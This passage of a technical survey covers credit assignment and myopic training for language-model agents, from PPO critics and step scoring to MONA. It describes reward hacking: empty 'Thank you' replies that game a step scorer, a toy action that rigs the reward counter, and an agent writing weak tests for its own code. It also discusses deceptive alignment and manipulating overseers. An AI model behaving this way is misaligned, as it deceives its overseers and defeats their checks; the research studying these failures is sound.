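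When a solution has nineteen sound steps and one fatal mistake, all twenty steps get the same negative credit. As in REINFORCE, the undeserved part averages out over many responses, but the noise can slow learning. Zhang estimates at one point that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but later writes that no universal multiplier of this kind exists. The later statement is safer. A reward of 0 or 1 can't vary more just because the task is longer, but each action usually makes less difference to it.

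Long tasks cause trouble in practice. Zhang cites a 2025 study of RAGEN, an agent-training system, in which agents given only whole-episode feedback settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. The survey treats this as one study's evidence of a failure, not as a general law.

### How PPO can become short-sighted

PPO credits each token with a fading sum of TD errors, the generalized advantage estimate. Suppose the critic is uninformative and gives every position the same value, c. There is then no TD error until the final reward R arrives, and with γ = 1 a token k steps before the end gets a credit of

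λᵏ(R − c)

At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the weight λᵏ is 0.36 after 20 tokens. After 100 tokens it is about 0.006, which *VAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, describes as effectively zero. After 1,000 tokens it is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

Such faint credit still has the right sign, so if nothing else affected the early tokens, the model would learn to choose them well, but extremely slowly. The agent becomes short-sighted when something nearer competes with the final reward, as GRAB's reward of 1 does. In the stretched hidden task, with λ = 0.95, PREPARE beats GRAB only over delays of up to 31 steps. In a language model, the competition can come from a penalty at each token for departing from the original model, or from the critic's errors.

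Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied a training failure caused by the critic. They trained models on mathematics problems that require a long chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. With standard PPO settings, the responses soon became much shorter and the scores fell. *VAPO* reports a similar collapse, in which the model eventually answered directly without any reasoning.

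Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score finished responses and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimates therefore rise as the response goes on, and each rise is a positive TD error. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.01 per token and ends near 0. With λ = 0.95, these rises add about 0.2 to the advantage of a token 100 steps from the end, whatever the final answer is. If the answer is wrong and the reward is −1, that token's advantage falls by only 0.006. Training then reinforces the early parts of right and wrong answers almost equally.

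Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias towards early tokens shortened the responses. The explanation seems incomplete, because a bonus shared by every possible token at a given point averages out. The critic's errors must also have favoured tokens that led to a quick answer. The experiments that repaired the critic are stronger evidence than the explanation.

Yuan and colleagues fixed this in two steps. Before training the model, they trained the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy until its estimates settled. During training, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the actor's credit. The final reward then reaches the critic's estimate at every token in full, so the actor can get credit for early steps through those estimates.

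On a model with 32 billion parameters and a context of about 8,000 tokens, this raised the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 5.6% to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. With twice the context, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The actor did best with λ between 0.95 and 0.99. At λ = 1, where credit does not fade with distance, it scored 29.4%, presumably because the credit became too noisy.

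The test without separate λ settings also scored 29.4%, so it may have measured the same noise and not the fading. *VAPO* has a clearer test. It builds on the same repair and removes one component at a time:

| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| *VAPO* without training the critic first | 11 |
| *VAPO* without separate λ settings | 33 |
| *VAPO* with a fixed λ for the actor | 45 |
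| Full *VAPO* | 60 |

The critic's starting point mattered most, which suggests that the decay of the final reward doesn't fully explain the collapse. Removing the separate settings still lowered the score by 27 points, which *VAPO* attributes to that decay.

The last component sets the actor's λ by the length of the response, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so credit reaches back about 5% of the response at any length. The first token still gets almost no credit directly from the final reward, with a weight of about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, in both cases. An opening step gets useful credit only if the critic's value estimates reflect its worth within the next 5% of the response.

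Work on better critics continues, for example in *TPPO* (2026). *TPPO* also describes SPPO, a method from the same year that avoids the problem by treating the whole response as a single action.

### Estimating values by restarting the model

A critic can seem well trained and still be poor at comparing steps. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO's critic with estimates of the chance of success, each based on 256 continuations from the same point. The critic passed a standard test of overall fit, but for most of training it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. One possible reason is that a critic can fit returns well just by separating easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it judge steps within a solution.

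Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with restarts:

1. The model writes a response, and a program divides it into reasoning steps.
2. At the start of each step, the model writes nine new continuations from the text so far.
3. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer is the estimated value at that point.
4. Each step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and all the tokens in the step share that advantage.

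If two of the nine continuations from before a step succeed and eight of the nine from after it succeed, the step's advantage is 0.67. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps have an advantage close to zero, so GRPO spreads credit over a lot of text that made little or no difference. VinePPO looks only one step ahead, as TD(0) does, but it estimates each value from complete outcomes, so it avoids a critic's errors.

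VinePPO's restarts require generating extra text. A response with ten steps needs 90 continuations, which together are about 45 times as long as the response if each is half its length on average. With 100 steps, the figure is about 450. In practice, fast text-generation software kept the slowdown much smaller. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and up to twice as long for one with 7 billion. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on competition mathematics in about a third of the time on the smaller model and two thirds on the larger one. These solutions were much shorter than today's long chains of thought, so it is unclear whether restarts would be worthwhile for those.

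### Scoring each step

A process reward model is a separate network that scores each reasoning step, usually for correctness. It can learn from human labels or from whether sampled continuations succeed. Zhang argues that these models are a form of credit assignment because they divide a single outcome among the steps. They give feedback without restarts and before the answer is known. Some safety proposals also use this feature.

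But scoring each step also adds early rewards, which the model can pursue, to a task that had only a final one. Standard reinforcement learning adds up the scores, so a long run of good-looking steps can score higher than a solution. The invented scores below show how.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong solution | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, −0.7, −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
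| Six planning steps, no solution | 0.8 six times | 4.8 | 0.8 |

When step scores are summed, the best policy is to plan forever. The opening step gets a credit of +1.2 even in the wrong solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this a structural bias because a few high scores can make up for incorrect steps.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed using the lowest score instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get 0. In the wrong solution above, the first four steps get −0.7 and the last gets 0. Adding more planning no longer helps, because extra steps can't raise the minimum.

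They compared the two rules on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%, close to the 48.3% from rewarding only correct answers. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. The runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the run without them.

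Taking the minimum didn't correct the scores themselves. In the table above, empty planning still scores higher than the correct solution, 0.8 compared with 0.6. When Cheng and colleagues used only the process reward model, reward hacking returned at about training step 270. The language model learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", which scored well because the process reward model scored each step without information about whether anything would follow. Changing how credit was spread delayed reward hacking, but preventing it required some rewards based on known correct answers.

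### Credit for turns

The turn is a natural unit of credit for agents that use tools. Fang and colleagues' method, ProxMO, keeps GRPO's comparison between whole attempts and adds a comparison between turns. For each turn, it takes the discounted return from that point and subtracts a weighted average of the returns that followed similar situations in the group's attempts. Situations get more weight when their descriptions share more distinctive words with the description of the current one.

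ProxMO's use of similar situations resembles the shared rules that made the bucket brigade assign credit wrongly, but it risks a milder error. It uses them only to compute a baseline, and credits each action with what followed it. In the hidden three-step task with γ = 1, this comparison gives the same credits as REINFORCE with an exact baseline. A poor match between situations adds noise, but it doesn't credit GRAB with PREPARE's reward.

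On ALFWorld's simulated chores, ProxMO succeeded in 90.6% of tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 94.5% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 70.3% and 79.8% for GRPO. Training took only 1.09% longer than with GRPO. ProxMO also increases the credit for rare successes and reduces the penalty for rare failures, but at the published settings this changes the credit by less than 3%. Most of the gain probably comes from comparing turns, and removing that comparison lowered performance more than removing the adjustment for rare outcomes.

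Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, assign credit on both time scales with a critic that has two outputs. One estimates the value before each response, and the other estimates it before each token. The turn's advantage sets the average credit for the response, and the token advantages only move credit around within it:

credit = turn advantage + α(token advantage − average token advantage in that response)

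With α = 1, a turn advantage of 0.4 and token advantages of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the tokens get 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. For tokens, Chen and colleagues set both γ and λ to 1, which avoids the fading seen with PPO. For turns, they set both to 0.95, so the final reward's direct weight falls by a factor of 0.95² per turn and is again about 0.006 after 50 turns. This matters little in short household tasks but could matter in software repair. Even a perfect critic would restore only the part lost through λ.

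With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA succeeded in 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 76.0% of WebShop tasks, about the same as ProxMO's 94.5% and 76.5%. VETTA's critic uses only the first two of the original model's 28 layers. In tests on a smaller model, this shortened critic worked better than the full one and cut the critic's computing time by about 87% and 91% on the two benchmarks. The error bars come from repeated evaluations of the same trained models, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

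### What a transcript can't settle

Several recent methods use a language model to judge which turns in a finished transcript mattered. Zhang shows that a transcript may not contain enough information to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

The proof uses a hidden state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The recorded text before the action is always the same, the action always matches the hidden state, and the reward is always 1. The table gives two possible worlds that would produce these records. They differ only in the reward for the action not taken.

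| Hidden state | Recorded action | Recorded reward | Reward for the other action, world A | Reward for the other action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 earns it half the time, so action 1 is better by 0.5 on average. In world B, it is worse by 0.5. More transcripts wouldn't help tell the worlds apart, because both produce the same ones.

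The example requires the action to be linked to something missing from the text. This can happen in logs from people, or from an agent that saw more than was logged. It doesn't happen when the model samples its action from probabilities that depend only on the recorded text. The action then works like a randomized experiment, so the averages behind REINFORCE and GRPO remain sound. The result is a stronger objection to judging credit by reading logs than to these methods.

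The remedy is to restore the situation and try both actions. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that everything after the action follows the same procedure. VinePPO's restarts come close to this for written solutions, although feeding the text back in may not recreate the model's internal state exactly. An agent on the web is harder to restart, because pages change and a tool may fail the second time. Zhang treats scores from critics, process reward models and language-model judges as predictions unless they have been checked this way. They can be useful in training, but they don't establish what caused the outcome.

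### Evidence at equal cost, and practice at large companies

The case for finer credit depends on what each comparison held equal.

| Method | Model sizes (parameters) | Basis of comparison | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | 1.1 and 7 billion | Time on the same hardware | Very long responses |
| Minimum step score | 1.5 and 7 billion | Number of training steps | Cost of training and running the scoring model |
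| ProxMO | 1.5 and 7 billion | Same settings, with almost equal time | Larger models |
| VETTA | 1.5 to 7 billion | 150 training updates | Total cost against methods without a critic |
| *VAPO* | 32 billion | Number of training updates | Cost of the critic |

VinePPO and ProxMO have the best evidence of a gain with equal compute, both on models of at most 7 billion parameters. On a larger model, *VAPO* matched DAPO, a refined variant of GRPO, with 60% as many updates, but each update also had to train a critic.

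Companies have published only some details of how they train their largest models. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which spreads credit uniformly, and Cheng and colleagues note that R1's developers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Yuan and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that ByteDance had used their repaired version of PPO, which uses a critic, in an internal model that scored 74 on AIME. Both accounts date from early 2025, before most of the turn-level methods appeared, so they are weak evidence about how developers train the leading agents of late 2026.

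## Does myopic training produce a myopic agent?

Myopic training doesn't reliably produce a myopic agent. Setting γ = 0 removes later rewards from the training signal, but the agent can still learn to pursue them if another part of the training process selects for them, or if the immediate reward already reflects what will happen later.

When a supervisor immediately gives a reward of 2 for PREPARE in the three-step task, myopic training produces far-sighted behaviour, but the agent's reasoning may or may not be far-sighted. The agent may have a habit of preparing, or it may predict the reward of 5 and use that prediction to work out what the supervisor will reward. AI safety researchers care about this difference because they hope that an agent that doesn't reason about distant consequences won't make long-term plans against its supervisors.

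### Does all learning leave some myopia?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked the opposite question, whether any training process could produce an agent with no myopia at all. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, he contrasts learning to predict with learning to act. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain and then sees rain knows which forecast to correct and in which direction. An agent that receives a reward doesn't know which of its actions earned it, or what other actions would have earned. To learn anything, it needs some assumption that links rewards to actions.

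One such assumption is that experience divides into episodes and each reward depends only on actions in the same episode. Another is ergodicity, meaning the environment keeps returning to the same situations whatever the agent does, so the agent can always try again. A third option is to learn a model first, such as a critic, and use its predictions to judge actions. Demski's *Partial Agency* describes learning as "basically episodic" and treats ergodicity and discounting as soft episode boundaries.

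A badly placed episode boundary makes an agent myopic even without discounting. If each episode of the three-step task ended after step 2, the reward of 5 would fall in the next episode. PREPARE would earn 0 and GRAB would earn 1, so REINFORCE with γ = 1 would teach the agent to grab.

Demski conjectured that every model linking rewards to actions leaves some form of myopia. If so, no learning method would encourage an agent to account for all its long-run effects. He presented this as intuition and didn't claim to believe it with high probability.

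Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that REINFORCE learns without a critic. Demski answered that it relies on episodes instead, since an episode that never ended would never produce an update. Shah then suggested a version without episodes that updates every earlier action each time a reward arrives, with a weight that shrinks by a factor d for each step between the action and the reward.

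Demski first saw the shrinking weight as a crude model of which actions cause which rewards. He later partly conceded that undeserved credit and blame should average out, so the weight is better understood as how much the system values distant rewards. The algebra supports this reading, because an action's total credit is the discounted return with γ = d. Demski called the method a plausible counterexample to his claim that learning to act needs a separate predictive model, though he still suspected it depends on ergodicity. The method doesn't remove myopia, because a low d makes the agent grab immediate rewards just as a low γ does.

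### Indifference between episodes and myopia within them

If episodes are independent, no action in one can affect the rewards in another, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring everything after the current episode. In *IID vs Myopia*, Demski corrects his own earlier tendency to equate this with myopia. Myopia in the stricter sense means ignoring later rewards that the agent could have influenced.

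Demski makes this precise by giving each decision its own set of weights over all the rewards. The table shows two cases for six steps that a designer has divided into two episodes of three.

| Objective | Weights at step 1 on rewards 1 to 6 | Weights at step 4 on rewards 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Episodic myopia | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |

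He calls an objective myopic if the weight it puts on the same reward depends on when the decision is made. In the second row, the reward at step 5 has full weight in the decision at step 4 but none in the decision at step 1. If the episodes are independent, this difference has no practical effect. If they aren't, the agent may pass up a large reward in the second episode to gain a small one in the first.

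Demski also explains why supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, should discourage such investments. Suppose a slightly worse answer to question 1 would make question 2 much easier. Training on question 1 weakens the computations that produced the worse answer. Training on question 2 then strengthens whatever computations answer the easy question, which needn't be the ones that made it easy. As with the rule that credits only the active component, the investment weakens the part of the network that makes it and strengthens another part.

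### An outer loop can undo a discount factor of zero

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners with a myopic objective really do ignore such opportunities. In their main reinforcement learning test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't observe. These are its rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
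|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. With γ = 0, the agent should defect. Defecting counts as a pass in this test because the designer wanted an agent that ignores its effect on the future.

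| Learner, all with γ = 0 | Result |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Almost always learned to defect |
| REINFORCE with population-based training | Often cooperated, especially with large populations and frequent selection |
| REINFORCE inside a second REINFORCE loop that counts the last T rewards | Showed cooperation only when T was above 1 |
| Q-learning | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs |

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and adds an outer loop of selection. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes the copies' settings, here the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

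The selection was less short-sighted than the learners themselves, even though it used only each learner's reward at the last step of the interval. A learner that usually cooperates has probably also cooperated at the previous step, and so tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector tends to earn −0.5. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one of them switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5 once, so the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. At the next step the copy also earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5. From then on both defectors earn −0.5, less than the cooperators' 0, and the outer loop begins to replace them.

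The second REINFORCE loop maximizes the sum of several rewards, so it has a longer horizon than the learner it trains.

Q-learning failed without any outer loop. It estimated each action's value as the average reward that had followed it. When an agent mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection earns 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row and earns −0.5 each time after the first, which pulls the estimate back down. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed at about −0.07. An average reward at that level corresponds to cooperating 86% of the time, in line with the 80–90% that Krueger and colleagues observed. The behaviour persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

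Here, hidden information leads an agent with a myopic objective to cooperate, whereas in the hidden three-step task it led an agent with a far-sighted objective to grab. In both cases, the learning rule treats an association between actions and rewards as an effect of the actions. However, to make Q-learning fail, Krueger and colleagues had to give the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection and fix the initial state as cooperation. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect.

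They also ran a supervised test much like Demski's two questions. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed this test by predicting values near 0, as Demski's argument suggests. With population-based training and a large population, learners often made the worse prediction now to get an easier one later.

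### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to the next copy after each step. A cooperating learner therefore improves the next reward of whichever learner arrives after it, so the rewards that the outer loop compares are no longer higher for cooperators. Context swapping reduced cooperation to near the level without an outer loop, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when a population of 10 went through selection at every step. Q-learning with context swapping passed in every run.

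In a more realistic simulation, a recommender system learned to predict which news articles users would click, and each recommendation changed users' interests and how often they came back. Population-based training with 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Above about 60% accuracy, it caused more drift even when the two methods were equally accurate. Context swapping had no clear effect on the drift. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this setting, because the copies of the environment diverge and the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

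These are all toy environments, and the simulation of news readers is crude, but they show that setting γ = 0 in the learning rule doesn't guarantee a myopic agent. A developer who trains ten agents myopically and keeps the one with the best results after a month has added an outer loop by hand that selects for whatever improves results over a month.

### Blocking gradients in a language model

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next token of existing text. A model trained this way can learn to compute something now because it will be useful later, even though the training looks myopic. Each prediction is scored only on the next token and doesn't change the text that follows, but gradients flow from later predictions back to earlier computations, as they do in a network that learns to remember the colour of a light.

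Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. Their alternative explanation is breadcrumbs, in which the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the results happen to be useful later too. To tell the two apart, they used myopic training. The gradient for the computation at one position normally adds up its effects on the loss at that position and all later ones, but myopic training keeps only the effect at the same position. Later positions can still read the earlier results, but training no longer adjusts the earlier computation to suit them.

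The first task rewards preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but with probability p it must apply a sine function to each of the ten previous numbers and give the sum. A small network can do this well only if it computes each sine when the corresponding number arrives. At p = 0.01, about 90% of the sines are never needed, yet the ordinary model learned to compute them in advance. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers 0.

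On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. These are the results for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, where lower is better:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| A new model that reads the ordinary model's earlier results and predicts only the next token | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower on average. This 0.12 gap in loss is only 6% of the 2.05 increase when the model has no access to earlier positions, so breadcrumbs explain most of the benefit of context. In the third row, a model that did not have to prepare for later tokens did better than the ordinary model by just 0.02, so preparation worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions very little.

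When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the benefit of pre-caching grew with model size. This comparison is less clean because the models had gone through ordinary training before the myopic training began. Every sequence was also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

### Do larger language models plan ahead?

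Later studies look for plans inside trained models, with mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets, for example by ending the second line with a word such as "night" when the first ended with "fright". In the largest models they tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a simple classifier could often predict the coming rhyme from their internal state at the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme appeared.

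A classifier may detect information that doesn't affect what the model writes. To test this, Ma and Rui replaced the internal state at the line break with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout. The Gemma result comes from five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90%. In the other models, the rhyme may still be determined somewhere in the second line, since the test replaced states only at the last word and the line break. Ma and Rui also cite a 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found signs of a plan at the line break.

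How far ahead a model plans seems to depend heavily on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models to predict the next token on two kinds of artificial data. On sequences generated by a grammar, the models' internal states held information mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, where a good first step depends on the rest of the route, the internal states held much more information about distant tokens. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found limited foresight in chain-of-thought reasoning. A classifier's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens.

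In these models, far-sighted behaviour can come from training data written by people who planned ahead. A poet chooses the words in the middle of a line with the rhyme in mind, so a model that predicts those words well has to reproduce some of the poet's planning. A model can therefore learn to plan even when its loss is myopic at every token.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. A competent agent trained with γ = 0 needs immediate rewards that already take the future into account. He calls the function that provides them an approval function, M(s, a), because it expresses how far the supervisor approves of an action when the agent takes it. For any such function there is an ordinary reward function whose optimal action values are exactly M:

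R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

In the visible three-step task with γ = 1, suppose the supervisor's approval is 5 for PREPARE and each of the two steps after it, 1 for GRAB, and 0 for the steps after GRAB. The formula gives PREPARE a reward of 5 − 5 = 0 and COLLECT a reward of 5 − 0 = 5, which are the original rewards. To score well under either kind of training, the agent must work out which action has the higher value, and predicting consequences helps equally with both. Ngo concludes that myopic training gives no particular reason to expect myopic thinking.

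Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the equivalence is weaker than it sounds. Approvals assigned at random are also the optimal values for some reward function, but nobody would expect an agent trained on them to seek power. Whether an agent learns to plan depends on how the supervisor chooses the approvals.

Ngo replies that useful approvals have to come from predicting consequences. This is hard for the supervisor. A program can train an agent to play Go by checking who won, whereas an approval function has to score each move when it is made. The supervisor could instead wait to see what happens and then approve or disapprove of each earlier action. But then an agent that has misled the supervisor by the end of the episode also gets approval for the steps that led to that.

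He doesn't think that judging actions in advance prevents manipulation either. In his example, an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph is a good start, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, the propaganda may sway the supervisor. If the prediction is less detailed than that, the supervisor can't reward other plans that depend on equally fine detail, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before assembly.

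### Shah's reply: small errors matter less

Shah agrees that myopic training probably won't produce myopic thinking. He still defends it, arguing that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic outcome score highest, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. For example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

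The three-step task with the extra action LOITER, which leaves the agent where it is, shows how an error can grow. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 0.1 for loitering and an episode can last 1,000 steps. The error adds up with each repetition, so the agent gets the highest total, about 105, by loitering 997 times and then preparing. If the supervisor instead mistakenly gives LOITER an approval of 0.1, PREPARE still gets 2, so the agent prepares immediately, however long the episode can last.

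Ngo objects that the error may lie in the process that produces the approvals. If the supervisor calculates approval by adding up predicted rewards, including the mistaken 0.1, the first LOITER gets an approval of about 105 and the agent still loiters. Shah's argument therefore requires a supervisor who can recognize a bad action without relying on a flawed sum of its consequences. He thinks people often judge actions this way, and that a supervisor with AI assistance could stay more capable than the agent. He doesn't expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary training, if at all, when the agent is more capable than its supervisor. MONA, a later method for preventing multi-step reward hacking, relies on this kind of approval.

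### Hubinger's case for myopic agents

Evan Hubinger, another AI alignment researcher, focuses more on how the agent thinks than on how it was trained. He sees myopic thinking as a solution to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A model that cares only about its current answer has no reason to do this. He accepts that a non-myopic training process might produce a myopic model.

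He doesn't think absolute myopia is enough. In a comment on *IID vs Myopia*, he points out that a myopic predictor could still choose a prediction that comes true because the predictor made it. He wants an objective that depends only on the output, not on its effects. Demski worries that this is hard to define precisely, since a designer can turn any goal about the world into a score for outputs by calculating each output's expected consequences.

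One objection to myopic agents is that hard problems require thinking far ahead. Hubinger proposed that a myopic model could handle them by imitating a far-sighted adviser, such as a person who can consult many copies of themselves, each able to do the same. The adviser would aim for good long-term results, but the model's only objective would be to match the adviser's answer. Ngo asked why training would favour a model that imitates an adviser pursuing some goal over a model that pursues the goal itself, since both would give much the same answers. Demski went further and doubted that "myopic" is a useful word for a system that imitates a non-myopic one.

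Hubinger replied that the two models would still differ internally, and that an imitator would copy even the adviser's odd habits. Suppose the adviser always recommends PREPARE, even after hearing that the reward of 5 has been cancelled. An imitator would keep preparing, but a model that optimized for reward would switch to GRAB. Imitation training penalizes that switch, so it can distinguish the two models, but only if the training data include cases where the adviser's habits conflict with maximizing reward.

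## Can myopic training be used to prevent multi-step reward hacking?

Myopic training can remove the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, and it has prevented such hacking in small experiments. It credits each action only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's forecast of its usefulness. However, the agent no longer learns long-term strategies whose value the overseer can't recognize, and it can still hack its reward within a single step.

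Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for that return and none of them is sufficient alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it can react to, so a long chain of thought without tool use is a single step.

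Suppose the three-step task has a third opening action, RIG, which gives no immediate reward but tampers with the counter that measures the final reward. COLLECT then gives a reward of 100, although the agent has collected nothing. This is a multi-step hack because the agent needs both RIG and COLLECT to get the 100. Any method that helps an agent connect PREPARE with the reward of 5 also helps it connect RIG with the reward of 100.

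Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to fail when agents find strategies that people don't understand. Early steps can also corrupt the evaluation of later ones, or lead to situations that people have never seen and can't judge.

### How MONA assigns credit

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), sets γ to 0 and adds a second reward, called approval. The two objectives differ in what counts when training adjusts the action at step t:

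| Method | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …] |
| MONA | E[rₜ + rᴬₜ] |

The approval, rᴬₜ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. The action gets no credit for later rewards or later approvals. An implementation can split each episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each reward, and run an ordinary policy-gradient update.

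In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the usual source of an agent's foresight "foresight-via-optimization", because the learning rule identifies which actions lead to reward. MONA replaces it with "foresight-via-reward", which comes from whoever sets the approval.

Without approval, the agent in the three-step task grabs. The table shows what changes when an overseer who knows what preparing is for gives that action an approval of 2.

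| Opening action | Immediate reward | Later reward | Ordinary credit (γ = 1) | Approval | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PREPARE | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| RIG | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The MONA agent prepares because the overseer recognized that preparing was useful and approved of it. Any approval above 1 would have the same effect. The agent still receives the reward of 5 at step 3, but only COLLECT gets credit for it.

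RIG gets no credit as long as the overseer sees no use for it, even if the overseer hasn't recognized it as tampering. Potential-based shaping would not help, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and RIG would still have the highest return.

### The theorem on control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues express this difference as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if the agent could score higher by controlling that variable directly. In a diagram with one decision, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a reward that counts in the objective.

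In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, all later states and rewards. The agent has an incentive to control them all because every later reward counts towards the action. With MONA, an action can still affect later rewards, but they don't count towards it. The agent therefore has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval.

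The theorem therefore leaves an incentive to manipulate the overseer. If the agent can make RIG look useful enough to earn an approval of 3, RIG scores higher than PREPARE, and the agent can hack the reward in a single step. The theorem also covers only the objective in the diagram. An outer loop that selected agents by their total return, like the population-based training that undid the effect of a discount factor of zero, would restore the incentive to pursue later rewards.

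Two further theorems concern performance. If the approval for each action equals the best return available afterwards, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the return an expert would get from there, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Neither theorem guarantees safety, because if "return" means the number on the rigged counter, ideal approval would give RIG a credit of 100.

### An agent that writes its own tests

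In the test-writing experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output. A fixed Gemini 1.5 Flash model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of this reward.

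Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent on 649 problems with both MONA and ordinary training, using ten random seeds for each. Both methods used the same scores, but only ordinary training also gave the agent's tests credit for the program's later success. Ordinary training achieved a higher measured return than MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests that the agent hadn't written.

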